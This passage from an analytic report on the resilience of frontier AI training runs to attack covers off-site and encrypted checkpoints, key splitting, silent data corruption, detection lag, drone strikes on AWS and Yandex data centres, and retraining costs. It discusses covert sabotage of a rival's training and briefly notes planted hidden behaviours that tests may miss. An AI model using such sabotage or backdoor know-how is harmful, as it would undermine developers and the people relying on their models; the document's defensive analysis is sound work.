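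A surviving checkpoint is useful only if the developer can load it. That requires the training code and the data in the right order, so both need off-site copies too. If the replacement cluster has fewer chips than the old one, the checkpoint also has to be redivided among them. ByteCheckpoint, the software that *Goku*'s developers used, can do this, but Wan and colleagues mention mistakes in the settings for redividing checkpoints as one cause of stalled runs. Recovery may take days longer than planned if the developer has never practised restoring its model on different machines.

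### The conflict with secrecy

Each additional copy of a checkpoint is also another that someone could steal. Backups are more useful late in a run, but theft is also more harmful, because a later checkpoint would save more work for both the developer and a thief, such as the rival in the earlier example who steals one on day 90.

Advice on preventing theft tends to favour keeping fewer copies of a model's weights (its parameters). In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) points out that most people who work with a model don't need to read the full weights, so a developer can give them interfaces that make copying difficult. RAND also expects the size of the files to help, because large transfers are easier to notice and block. In a later report on protecting the ideas behind AI models, RAND says that a developer can centralise weights on secured servers, whereas ideas spread through documents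 and conversation.

Centralising the weights makes theft harder and destruction easier. RAND's 2024 report doesn't resolve this conflict because it covers only theft, leaving availability and integrity out of scope. A developer that followed its advice without considering sabotage could end up with a single, well-guarded copy. Off-site backups also make it slightly harder to spot theft by the size of a transfer. When a 14-terabyte backup leaves the building every day, a large transfer is no longer suspicious in itself, so monitoring has to check where it is going.

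Whether to keep an off-site copy depends on how much harm theft would do. If an attack destroys the site on day 90, the copy saves the developer about $430 million of repeated training. If the chance of such an attack is 1%, the expected saving is $4.3 million. Suppose the copy also raises the chance of theft by a tenth of a percentage point. It is then worth keeping unless theft would do more than $4.3 billion of harm. A company might put the harm below that, while a government that feared losing a decisive lead might put it far above. For a developer that plans to publish its weights, secrecy matters only until release.

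Encryption eases the conflict considerably. If the developer encrypts the checkpoint before it leaves the training site and never keeps the key at the storage site, a thief who copies the 14-terabyte file from storage can't read it. The model is also held unencrypted in the training cluster's memory, which is usually the more attractive target, so a well-encrypted backup should add little to the risk of theft.

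The key then needs protecting too. It is only a few dozen bytes long and easy to back up, but if every copy is lost, the checkpoint is as good as destroyed. If the only key is in a building that burns down, the off-site copy of the checkpoint is useless. If one person holds a spare key, that person can be bribed or threatened.

Splitting the key among several people protects against both dangers. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each of three people receives one other point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key. One person alone can't work out the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. The developer can therefore lose one of the three points and still recover the key, while a thief has to compromise two people. With curves instead of straight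 lines, the developer can require three holders out of five, or any other combination. Recovery is slower, though, because enough of the holders must be alive, reachable and willing to cooperate after an attack.

Offline storage protects checkpoints from an intruder who can reach everything on the network. The developer writes a checkpoint to drives or tapes, disconnects them and locks them away. Someone has to handle them each time, so these copies will probably be less frequent than online ones. With one a week, the average loss in the 100-day example is three and a half days, or $16.8 million, about a twenty-fifth of the loss from an attack on day 90 that leaves no copy. A developer can combine the two methods, with an encrypted daily copy online for most emergencies and a weekly one offline in case an intruder destroys the rest.

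None of these measures protects the model once training resumes. The replacement cluster has to decrypt the checkpoint and hold the parameters in its own memory, so it needs the same security as the original site. A developer that rents machines in a hurry after an attack may not get that security, and may then have to choose between a longer delay and a greater risk of theft.

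## What if the damage is hidden and found late?

An off-site copy protects a developer's work only if the work was sound when it was copied. If an attacker secretly damages a training run, every later checkpoint, including off-site copies, may contain the damage. The developer has to return to a checkpoint from before the damage began and loses all the training since then. The loss therefore depends more on the detection lag, the time between the start of the damage and its discovery, than on how far into the run the attack happens.

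### How the detection lag sets the loss

Suppose the damage begins on day b and the developer discovers it on day d. The last sound checkpoint dates from day b, so in the delay formula the surviving work is b days, and the day of discovery takes the place of the day of the attack. If the developer still has that checkpoint and all its machines, the delay is:

D = H + (d − b)

H now includes the time needed to find and remove the cause. In the 100-day example, if damage begins on day 10 and is found on day 90, the project loses 80 days of training, or $384 million, compared with five days, or $24 million, if the damage begins on day 85.

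So early damage is the costlier kind if it stays hidden, but the developer also has longer to notice it. To see how much this matters, assume that the developer has the same chance, p, of noticing the damage on each day, and that tests at the end of the run find anything it has missed. If n days of the run remain when the damage begins, the average lag in days is:

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p

| Chance of noticing on any one day | Average loss if damage begins on day 10 | Average loss if damage begins on day 85 |
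|---|---|---|
| None before the final tests | 90 days | 15 days |
| 1% | 60 days | 14 days |
| 5% | 20 days | 11 days |
| 50% | 2 days | 2 days |

A developer that notices nothing until the end loses six times as much to early damage as to late damage. If it has a 50% chance of catching the problem each day, it loses about two days whether the damage is early or late. This simplifies by keeping the chance constant, when damage that builds up probably becomes easier to see.

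The calculation also assumes that the developer has kept its old checkpoints. If it keeps only the last three, saved up to ten minutes apart, all of them will contain any damage that is more than half an hour old. The developer then has to restart training from the beginning. If it finds the damage on day 90, it loses 90 days of training, whether the damage began on day 10 or day 85.

### Would the developer notice?

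Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the lag could be long. They think a state could quietly degrade a rival's training so that the finished model turns out "lackluster". They add that the developer might not recognise a poor result as sabotage, because training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. They see this concealment as an advantage over an open attack because it would cause less diplomatic fallout.

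MIRI replies that developers track a model's performance closely during pretraining and would plausibly notice interference long before the run was complete. If they missed it at first, they could return to the last good checkpoint or start again, so the attack would set them back but not stop them. Banerjee and Aarne give a reason to expect developers to detect tampering with the parameters quickly. Developers record the model's error at each checkpoint, so a sudden jump would stand out against the earlier curve.

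A developer can see a sudden fall in quality by comparing the model with its own earlier performance. If the model has been weaker than it should be since early in the run, the developer needs another way to know how good it should be. MIRI's essay gives Hendrycks and colleagues some support on this point, noting in its discussion of monitoring that developers have been unable to predict how well their next model will do at particular tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

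The two sides also judge success differently. MIRI asks whether covert damage could reliably stop a project, which an 80-day loss would not do. But that loss would be enough for a state that is 60 days behind to catch up.

### Evidence from accidents

Training runs go wrong by accident often enough to give some idea of how long detection takes. The most visible sign is a spike in the loss, a measure of the model's error. When the loss jumped or stopped falling properly in the training of Google's PaLM and Meta's OPT-175B, two large language models from 2022, engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with different data or settings. Such rollbacks are still routine, as in the *Gemini 2.5* run.

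Silent data corruption is harder to notice because a faulty chip gives a wrong result without reporting an error, and training continues with the wrong number. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two figures for how often this happens. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during the training of its first Gemini models. At those rates, a 100-day run would have between seven and 14 such events. The figures can include only the cases that engineers found.

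Ma and colleagues also studied 15 servers that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they produced such errors. They trained identical models on each faulty server and on a healthy one. Their software made all healthy servers give exactly the same results, so any difference had to come from the faults. During pretraining, the loss was almost the same on faulty and healthy servers, but the parameters drifted apart. One server computed correctly for 450 steps before its model began to drift. Ma and colleagues conclude that corruption may affect a run "for an unknown period" before a spike appears.

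Most of these errors look like ordinary numbers. For *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in a data-centre GPU for more than three million simulator hours. Only 1.01% of the silent errors produced infinities or other invalid numbers, which are the easiest to catch.

A model with different parameters is not necessarily worse, though. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model (trained it further for a narrow task) on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models trained on faulty servers did about as well as the one trained on a healthy server. Their answers differed from its answers no more than if they had seen the training data in another order.

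On two of the servers that were exceptions, the loss jumped midway through fine-tuning and then settled, and the final models performed normally. On another, the loss jumped near the end, and the final model got every question in one of the tests wrong. That model had no time left to recover, but a developer could have undone the damage with little retraining, because the last good checkpoint would have been only slightly older than the final model.

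Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, measured the harm in lost training. They introduced artificial faults into the training of three small models, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters. Each run lasted 10,000 steps and had a fault about every 100 steps. At the end, the models were about as good as undamaged ones had been 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by roughly 30 to 40 steps on average. As a stress test, they deliberately made faults much more frequent than they are in practice.

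With damage like this, a rollback may not be the quickest remedy. Going back to the start would have meant repeating 10,000 steps, while training on from the damaged state might have needed only 3,000 to 4,000 more. So if a sound checkpoint exists, the developer has to repeat at most the training done during the detection lag, and can lose less if the damaged model is still worth improving. Further training is a remedy only for lost capability, because it gives no assurance of removing a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted.

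Google's experience suggests that a developer can shorten the lag considerably once it knows what to look for. On earlier large runs, engineers could take many hours to find a machine with silent faults, and then had to repeat many steps. For *Gemini 2.5*, Google's system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared the results chip by chip, identifying faulty chips within a few minutes. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps. Of those repeats, 6% confirmed real corruption and the rest were false alarms. In the 100-day example, repeating 0.25% of the training would cost $1.2 million.

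Mistakes in a developer's own software can stay hidden much longer. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the company's account of training its own language models, mentions a subtle bug in how the software divided a model among chips. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the model had trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) when the team saw that it was doing worse than expected. Several chips had started from the same random numbers when each should have had its own. The model was still learning, but the bug limited how good it could get. *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, another summary of the playbook, credits the discovery to the team's rigorous comparisons of the model's progress. The team had to start again because the error dated from the first step, which left no clean checkpoint.

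This case supports both sides of the dispute. The developer noticed the bug, as MIRI would expect, and recovered. But it noticed only after a trillion tokens of training, and it lost all of that work. Sabotage could take even longer to notice than an accidental bug like this one, because an attacker would try to hide it.

### Limiting the loss

The simplest protection is to keep old checkpoints, which limit the loss once the damage is found, though they don't help the developer find it sooner. It's enough to keep daily copies from the past week and weekly ones from before that, which comes to about 20 by the end of the 100-day run. At 14 terabytes each, they take up 280 terabytes, a fifth of the space that a hundred daily copies would need. If the developer has to go back to a weekly copy instead of a daily one, it may have to repeat up to a week of extra training, at a cost of up to $33.6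 million.

To find hardware faults early, a developer can watch for unusual updates and repeat the suspicious steps. Altenbernd and colleagues found that this brought damaged models back to normal and slowed training by only about 1%. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) report slowdowns of 1.65% to 6.76% for a broader set of protections, also on small models. In the 100-day example, a 1% slowdown adds one day, or $4.8 million, and a 6.76% slowdown adds almost a week. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a spare group of machines that repeats another group's work at each step, so that software can compare the results. In a run with 20 groups, this would need 5% more machines and could check each group once every 20 steps.

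Repeating a step catches a chip that makes occasional errors. It doesn't catch bad data or a bad program, because the second calculation gives the same wrong result as the first. To catch those, the developer has to re-run samples of the training with an independently checked copy of the program, preferably on different machines, and compare the results with the original. Training a model twice doubles the cost, so for the largest runs a developer can afford to repeat only samples. Different hardware can give slightly different results even when nothing is wrong. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta describes training tens of models on both Nvidia and AMD chips, with losses that agreed to within 0.3%.

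An exact comparison requires the same software, as well as the saved random-number states and data order. Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026), a set of training slides, describes using such a comparison to test software updates. The laboratory adapts a program that others maintain, and took in 46 updates in seven weeks. After each update, it trains for 50 steps and requires the results to match an earlier run exactly. If they don't, engineers look for the change responsible.

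Re-running a 1% sample of a 100-day run costs about $4.8 million. If the damage affects every step after it begins, any sample from the damaged period will reveal it. A single damaged hour would probably go undetected, since a 1% sample is unlikely to include it.

Samples can also establish when continuous damage began. Suppose a developer has a checkpoint for each of the past 90 days. It re-runs an hour of training from the middle checkpoint. If the results match the original, the damage came later, and if they don't, it came earlier. Each test halves the remaining period, so seven are enough to find the day the damage began. They cost about $1.4 million in computing, much less than restarting from an earlier checkpoint than necessary.

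All of this depends on good records. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a full record of every change to the parameters would include the parameters before and after each step, the optimizer state, the settings, the random numbers and the batch of data. They warn that storing this much would be a major bottleneck. A step in Meta's large run took about 20 seconds, so saving a 14-terabyte checkpoint after every step would produce about 60 petabytes a day and fill the 240 petabytes of storage Meta had for Llama 3 in four days. A smaller record contains only the program, the settings, the order of the data and occasional checkpoints. The developer can use these to recalculate the steps between checkpoints.

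The developer can also sign each checkpoint digitally. The signature proves that the file hasn't changed since then, which protects against someone swapping in another model, but it doesn't prove that the model was sound when it was signed. During training, the parameters change at every step, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne therefore see promise in repeatable runs that outsiders can audit, though they say the methods need more research.

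Developers need separate checks for data. They can filter out suspicious material and log where each item came from and what they did to it. Banerjee and Aarne consider the available filters inadequate for datasets of trillions of tokens, because even very accurate ones let some harmful material through. Stricter filters also discard good data, which can make the model weaker. Logs don't prevent the damage, but they limit the loss by showing when training first used the bad data. If that was on day 70, the checkpoint from day 69 is free of it, even if the file was already bad when the run began.

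These measures also slow researchers down through extra approvals and restricted access, and Banerjee and Aarne think this friction keeps companies from adopting many of them.

### When the developer cannot tell which checkpoint is clean

A developer may know that something is wrong without knowing when it began. Suppose it discovers damage on day 90 of a 100-day run and believes, but isn't certain, that the checkpoint from day 60 is clean. Starting over delays the run by 90 days. Going back to day 60 delays it by 30 days if the checkpoint is clean. If the checkpoint is damaged and the developer finds out only when the run ends 40 days later, it has to start over then and finishes 130 days late.

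If the checkpoint has a 10% chance of being bad, going back to day 60 causes an average delay of 40 days, less than half the delay from a restart. Going back has the shorter average delay as long as the chance of a bad checkpoint is below 60%. These figures exclude the investigation, which adds time in either case.

The calculation relies on the final tests to reveal any remaining damage, which is reasonable if the attacker has only made the model weaker. But Banerjee and Aarne judge that tests of a model's answers are unlikely to find a behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. Examining the parameters directly may find more, but it takes a lot of computing and can still fail. If a hidden behaviour could do great harm, the developer may have to start again even when the day-60 checkpoint is probably clean. A restart helps only if the program, the data and the machines are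 clean too.

If the developer discovers the damage after release, it may also have to distrust what the model has produced. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding system whose developer learns that it is compromised after the public has used it for nine months. Companies and the government can no longer tell which of their software is safe and have to rewrite much of it. Developers increasingly train new models on text that older ones wrote, so a compromised model could also affect its successors.

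A false alarm can be just as expensive. If a developer hears on day 90 that someone tampered with the first week of its run, and it can't check the claim, it may throw away 90 days of good work. If it has kept the records and the early checkpoints, it can re-run that week for $33.6 million and compare the results. An exact match would show that the week's calculations were sound, but the developer would still have to check the program and data separately.

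## How long does it take to replace destroyed hardware?

A developer with a sound checkpoint still needs machines to load it on. If an attack has destroyed the old ones, the delay depends on how soon the developer can find others (the recovery time H in the delay formula) and how fast they are (the relative speed r). The best direct evidence comes from two series of drone strikes in 2026, on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the Gulf and on Yandex in Russia.

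### Amazon Web Services in the Gulf

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres that are meant to fail independently. At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones hit two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reported that the third Emirati zone kept running. On 3 March, The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported AWS's estimate that it would need "at least a day" to restore power and connectivity fully. AWS also warned that the physical damage would probably make recovery slow.

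Six months later, neither region was back to normal. On 15 September, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones or only in Bahrain, and was still trying to recover data from the other two Emirati zones. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* gives these details for comparison with the Yandex case. By this account, the loss was larger than the two sites in the Council on Foreign Relations article, because it included every zone in Bahrain.

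AWS was replacing equipment in the Emirates by then, but it gave no completion date for the Emirates or Bahrain and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Most of its customers had resumed work in other regions long before then.

However, the six-month outage reflects the length of the war as well as repair time, because an operator has little reason to install new machines in a building that may be hit again. Drones struck AWS in Bahrain again in April, according to Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026), and cruise missiles hit it later.

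### Yandex in Russia

Between 8 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six major data centres. Two shut down completely and the third lost several sections. *«Поглупела и лагает»* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian news outlet NV, puts the power of the three sites at 12, 63 and 40 megawatts. The total, 115 megawatts, is about a ninth of the power of Amazon's New Carlisle campus.

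Yandex had prepared for a smaller loss, regularly practising shutting down one of its six data centres and moving the work to the other five, Meduza reports. If all six were the same size and had just enough spare capacity to cover the loss of one, any three could carry 60% of the normal load. After the last strike, Yandex's cloud service switched to emergency mode, which one Russian analyst took to mean that it had run out of spare capacity. Yandex advised its cloud customers to arrange backup capacity with three competitors. A week later, a drone hit a data centre of one of those competitors, VK, although VK said its services kept running.

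Even so, Yandex restored its main services fairly quickly. Customers could use its language models again by 14 October, three days after the last strike, but with limits on increasing their use, according to *После атаки дронов на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил работу большинства сервисов* (2026). Most other key services took until the end of October. Yandex's engineers said the company also opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months, according to the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

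The speed came largely from preparation. Yandex said it would not raise its capital spending for the year because it had already invested in reserve capacity, according to 72news.ru's *Яндекс объявил финансовые результаты за III квартал 2026 года* (2026). Replacing the damaged equipment is slower, since deliveries could take up to six months, according to a single industry source in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026).

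The most important machines for AI training were three supercomputers at two of the damaged sites. In the Council on Foreign Relations article of 16 October, Martin expected the strikes to set back Russian AI because Russia would struggle to replace the Nvidia chips. Ten days later, Yandex announced that all three were undamaged. It had already moved them and would use them again to train language models, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы*. CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) notes that the company gave no restart date.

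If Yandex's account is correct, Russia has lost the use of these chips for weeks or months, which is much less serious than losing them permanently. However, Yandex had good reason to reassure customers and investors.

It is unclear whether the strikes stopped any of Yandex's training runs. According to *«Яндекс» не сбавляет обороты даже несмотря на атаки на дата-центры* (2026), an executive said on 20 October that the company's AI plans had not changed and that a major update to its assistant, Alice, would appear within weeks. In November, NV reported complaints on social media that Alice had become slower and made more mistakes. But the update may have been nearly finished before the strikes, and the complaints may have had other causes.

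### What the strikes show about copies

Both cases support keeping a copy at another site. Yandex recovered 97.16% of the cloud data affected by the strikes and lost the other 2.84%, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. Customers who had turned on Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Yandex now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines, but customers can switch them off.

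Even with a 97% recovery rate, a checkpoint split across many drives could still be lost. If a developer splits a checkpoint across 100 drives in one building with no spare pieces, and each drive independently has a 97% chance of surviving, the chance that all 100 survive is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Real storage systems keep spare pieces so that they can rebuild a few missing ones, but an attack may destroy more than that. A complete copy stored elsewhere would still let the developer restore the checkpoint.

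Data can also survive but be temporarily inaccessible. Yandex's file-storage service, Disk, keeps copies of each file at different sites, but with three sites damaged, some files had no accessible copy. Engineers spent several weeks reassembling racks of drives and repairing damaged files, Vedomosti reports. By the end of November they had restored access to 99.99% of the data and had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost.

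A wait like that counts as recovery time for a training run. Suppose a developer's only recent checkpoint is on intact drives in a damaged building, and getting them out and working takes three weeks. The developer loses no training, but H is at least 21 days even if new machines are ready the next morning. If an older copy is available at once, the developer should use it unless repeating the missing work would take longer than the wait.

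We can learn less from these cases about how quickly a large run could restart. There is no public evidence that either attack interrupted a frontier training run (one for a model among the most capable of its time). Many AWS customers needed only a modest number of ordinary servers, which another region could easily supply, but a developer in the 100-day example needs 100,000 accelerators in one place, or in a few places with very good connections. Yandex did have to rehouse machines that train AI models, but they were much smaller than a frontier cluster. They were also three independent machines, according to a source cited by CNews, so Yandex could put them in different buildings.

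### Ways to resume training

A developer whose training site has been destroyed can get computing power back in several ways, and it can try more than one at once. The times in the table are rough estimates, based on the 2026 cases where possible. Entries marked as assumptions have no direct evidence behind them.

| Way to resume | Likely time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Use spare machines at another site | Days to weeks | Yandex's language models were back in three days and its new zone opened in 13 |
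| Take machines from customer services | Days to weeks | Assumption |
| Rent machines | Weeks to months | Assumption, given the present shortage |
| Move surviving machines to another building | Weeks to months | Yandex moved its supercomputers in less than three weeks but gave no restart date |
| Repair the site | Six months to a year or more | AWS sites unfinished after six months; up to six months for deliveries to Yandex |
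| Build a new site | Up to two years | Epoch AI's data on the largest AI data centres |

Using spare machines is the fastest way to replace destroyed hardware, but few companies leave 100,000 accelerators idle when they could rent them out. A large developer's reserve is usually the computing power that serves its customers. Yandex uses its supercomputers for its services and for training, which suggests that the same machines can often do both.

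Not every cluster that serves customers is suitable for training, though. Answering a user's question may take only a handful of chips, and separate groups of chips don't need to exchange data. In training, all the chips have to combine their results at every step or every few steps, so a company could have 100,000 accelerators serving customers in 20 cities and still be unable to train efficiently on them. Machines that it bought for training and later switched to serving customers are easier to return to training.

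Diverting chips from customers costs the company revenue. At the $2 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier, 100,000 accelerators earn $4.8 million a day. If all the completed work survives an attack on day 10, the company has to divert them for the remaining 90 days of training and loses $432 million in revenue. After an attack on day 90, it diverts them for only ten days and loses $48 million, one-ninth as much. The loss from the early attack may be smaller if repairs finish within the 90 days, because the company can then return the machines to customers sooner. However, the rental price may understate the loss in both cases, because customers who leave during a shortage may not come back.

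Management may not want to divert machines to training at all. When Yandex restored its financial services, it began with payments and access to money, because people needed those immediately. A company that applied the same priorities to its chips would put training last, and might even move machines from training to customer services. Governments can also give other services priority over training. On 2 November, Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's commercial data-centre operators to reserve 10% of their capacity, which the government intends for a list of services that must stay available during attacks and internet shutdowns, according to Vedomosti. A government that saw AI training as vital to national security could instead requisition machines for it.

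A developer with only one site could rent replacement hardware if enough is available. The American Security Project found that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, which suggests that a developer could not rent 100,000 connected accelerators on short notice without displacing other customers, whom it may have to pay to leave. An attack makes the shortage worse because the victim and its customers start looking for machines at the same time. The Insider reports that after the strikes on Yandex, market participants expected higher prices for servers and cloud services in Russia.

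A developer that is expanding can also use chips from deliveries already on their way. Epoch AI projects that New Carlisle will add the equivalent of 928,000 H100s between October 2026 and early 2028, or very roughly 60,000 a month. At that rate, the chips for a run on 100,000 H100s would arrive in less than two months. New machines come in large batches, so the wait could be much shorter or longer. They also need a finished building with power and cooling, and if the attack has destroyed the building they were meant for, the developer has nowhere to run them. Using them for the interrupted run also delays whatever the developer had planned to do with them.

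Building a new data centre is the slowest way to recover the lost capacity. Epoch AI found that the largest AI data centres take under two years to build, which is fast for such projects, and an ordinary developer could need longer. Rebuilding on the old site should save some time, because the land, permits and grid connection are already there, unless the developer decides that the location is no longer safe. Tom's Hardware reports that after the Iranian strikes, officials in the Emirates suggested building data centres underground, which would protect them better but cost even more.

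### Gladstone AI's estimate

Before the 2026 strikes, one of the few public estimates of repair time came from the 2025 report by Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI, an American AI security company. The estimate, quoted earlier, was at least six months and perhaps a year. It was a single informal answer, not based on delivery records or experience of a real strike, so it is weak evidence for how long repairs take in general.

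The later evidence fits it fairly well. AWS had not fully restored its damaged sites after six months, and the industry source in Russia said deliveries alone could take up to six months. But AWS suffered repeated attacks during a war, and sanctions make it hard for Russia to buy foreign equipment. A developer in a country at peace, with good access to suppliers, could replace its hardware faster, although one that needs a large number of the newest accelerators could take longer because they are harder to replace than ordinary cloud servers.

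Even if the estimate is right, it covers how long the site would be out of service, not how long the project would be delayed. A year-long outage delays a training run by a year only if the developer has nowhere else to continue it. Most AWS customers were working again while the damaged buildings were still idle, and Yandex had its language models running within days.

### What this means for the delay

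The next table applies the delay formula to these times for a 100-day run. We assume that a recent off-site checkpoint survives, so the developer has no training to repeat, and that training resumes at the same speed.

| How the developer resumes | H | r | Delay if attacked on day 10 | Delay if attacked on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to equally fast machines | 14 | 1 | 14 days | 14 days |
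| Moves to machines with three-quarters of the speed | 14 | 0.75 | 44 days | 17 days |
| Rents a quarter of the old computing power | 60 | 0.25 | 330 days | 90 days |
| Waits for a six-month repair | 180 | 1 | 180 days | 180 days |
| Waits for a one-year repair | 365 | 1 | 365 days | 365 days |
| Builds a new site with computing power twice as fast | 730 | 2 | 685 days | 725 days |

The longest delay is about 50 times the shortest, and most of that difference comes from H. The date of the attack matters most on the slowest machines, where the early attack delays the project 240 days more than the late one.

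In the last row, the late attack causes the longer delay even though no work is lost. After the early attack, replacement hardware with twice the computing power cuts the remaining training from 90 days to 45, which makes up for a small part of the two-year wait. After an attack on day 90, only ten days of training remain, so the faster hardware saves only five. Replacement hardware could easily be faster after a long outage, because the developer would probably buy newer chips than the ones it lost.

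A developer can also combine two of these approaches. It can rent slower machines immediately and go back to its own site when the repairs are finished. Let R be the number of days from the attack until the old computing power returns. The developer trains at speed r from day H to day R after the attack, and completes r(R − H) days' worth of work in that time. Without the attack it would have completed R days' worth, so when it returns to full speed it is behind by:

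R − r(R − H)

It then stays that far behind until the end. With a quarter of the computing power after 60 days and a full repair after 180, the delay from the attack on day 10 is 180 − 0.25 × 120, or 150 days. That is less than half the 330 days the developer would lose if it stayed on the rented machines, and less than the 180 days it would lose by waiting for the repair without renting.

The expression applies only if the run is still going when the repair is finished. After the attack on day 90, the developer needs only 40 days on the rented machines and finishes 100 days after the attack, 80 days before the repair is done, so the repair does not shorten the 90-day delay. A fast repair can therefore help a lot after an early attack, but after a late one the developer mainly needs hardware it can use soon, even if that hardware is slow.

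### Why spare capacity matters so much

Suppose two developers each lose a site with 100,000 accelerators in the middle of a training run. The first has 400,000 more at four other sites, all suitable for training but busy serving customers. The second has no other sites. Both have a recent off-site checkpoint.

The developer with five sites has lost a fifth of its computing power, but it can choose which of its activities to cut. If it puts the run first, it moves the checkpoint, clears 100,000 accelerators of customer work and restarts in perhaps two weeks. Customers then have less computing power until the damaged site is repaired. The developer with a single site has no other activities to cut, so unless it can rent or buy machines elsewhere, it waits for the repair and finishes six months to a year late.

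Recovery time depends on how much suitable computing power is left outside the damaged area, compared with what the run needs. A developer that owns five data centres can take longer to recover than one that owns none if its run needs all five. The developer without data centres may recover quickly if its cloud provider has enough machines elsewhere and agrees to give it priority, which the developer can secure by contract in advance.

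An attack on several sites reduces the larger developer's advantage. If the developer loses three of its five sites, it has 200,000 accelerators left. It can still train at full speed, but that takes half of them and leaves 100,000 for customers' work, down from 400,000. The developer would then be under strong pressure to give customers priority. Yandex lost about half of its major sites within four days, after rehearsing for the loss of one.

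Spare capacity also helps only if the developer starts using it promptly. Early repair estimates can be far too optimistic, as customers who read AWS's "at least a day" as a forecast found out. If moving the run takes 14 days but the developer first waits 30 days for a repair that never happens, H rises from 14 to 44 days. Starting the move and the repair on the same day avoids this. If the repair turns out to be quick, the developer has wasted only part of what it spent preparing a second cluster, whereas each day it waits before starting the move adds a day of delay.

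## How much does it cost to train the model again?

If an attack destroys every checkpoint as well as the machines, the developer has to train the model again from the beginning, even after replacing the machines. In the earlier examples, this cost as much as the original training. A second attempt should usually be cheaper, because the developer already knows which design, data and settings work and doesn't have to repeat the experiments that failed. Methods may also have improved since the first run began, and newer chips may be faster or cheaper.

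### Final runs and experiments

Most of a developer's research computing goes to something other than the runs that produce its released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis from March 2026, compared three companies:

| Company | Period | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
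| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A final run here includes both pretraining and post-training. The rest of the money pays for experiments of various sizes, synthetic data (training material that AI models write), and models the company never releases.

The shares are rough. For OpenAI, Epoch AI started with press reports of documents the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. It then estimated the cost of each released model. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The two Chinese companies reported their spending in stock-market filings, but the cost of their final runs is again an estimate. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. Denain and Wu point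 out that experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the money.

Suppose the developer in the 100-day example spends $4.8 billion on research computing, and the $480 million run is a tenth of that. An attack on day 90 that wipes out the whole run destroys $432 million of training, or 9% of the total. Most of the other $4.3 billion bought knowledge of what works, which the developer keeps if its experimental results and staff survive. If it lost them and had to repeat even a quarter of the earlier work, that would cost about $1.1 billion, more than twice as much as the final run. Some of the experiments in any year are for later models, so a tenth is only a rough guide to the final run's share of spending on one project.

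### What know-how is worth

The delay formula counts only training days saved in a checkpoint as surviving work. Know-how also survives, but it counts as a reduction in the work needed to train the model again.

One way to estimate the value of a developer's know-how is to compare developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used data on 809 language models to separate the effect of computing power from that of methods. Improvements shared across the field cut the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Differences between companies were larger. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less computation than others for the same result. A developer that lost its staff and records and had to rebuild from published methods could therefore have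 to spend much more on computing. Know-how matters less for the best models, where computing power explained 80–90% of performance.

Mertens and colleagues also found large differences within companies. After they adjusted for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used computation about 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. So a skilled team does not always get equally good results from the same amount of computation. But these models were built for different purposes, and two runs of the same recipe should differ much less.

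Outsiders have repeated breakthroughs with far less information than the original team had. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small group of academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers released their own within months, some using several times less training computation. A team with its own code, logs and results should do better, but it still has to repeat the training. Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for a new run.

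### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls each year. Estimates range from about 3 to 60, partly because the researchers measure different things.

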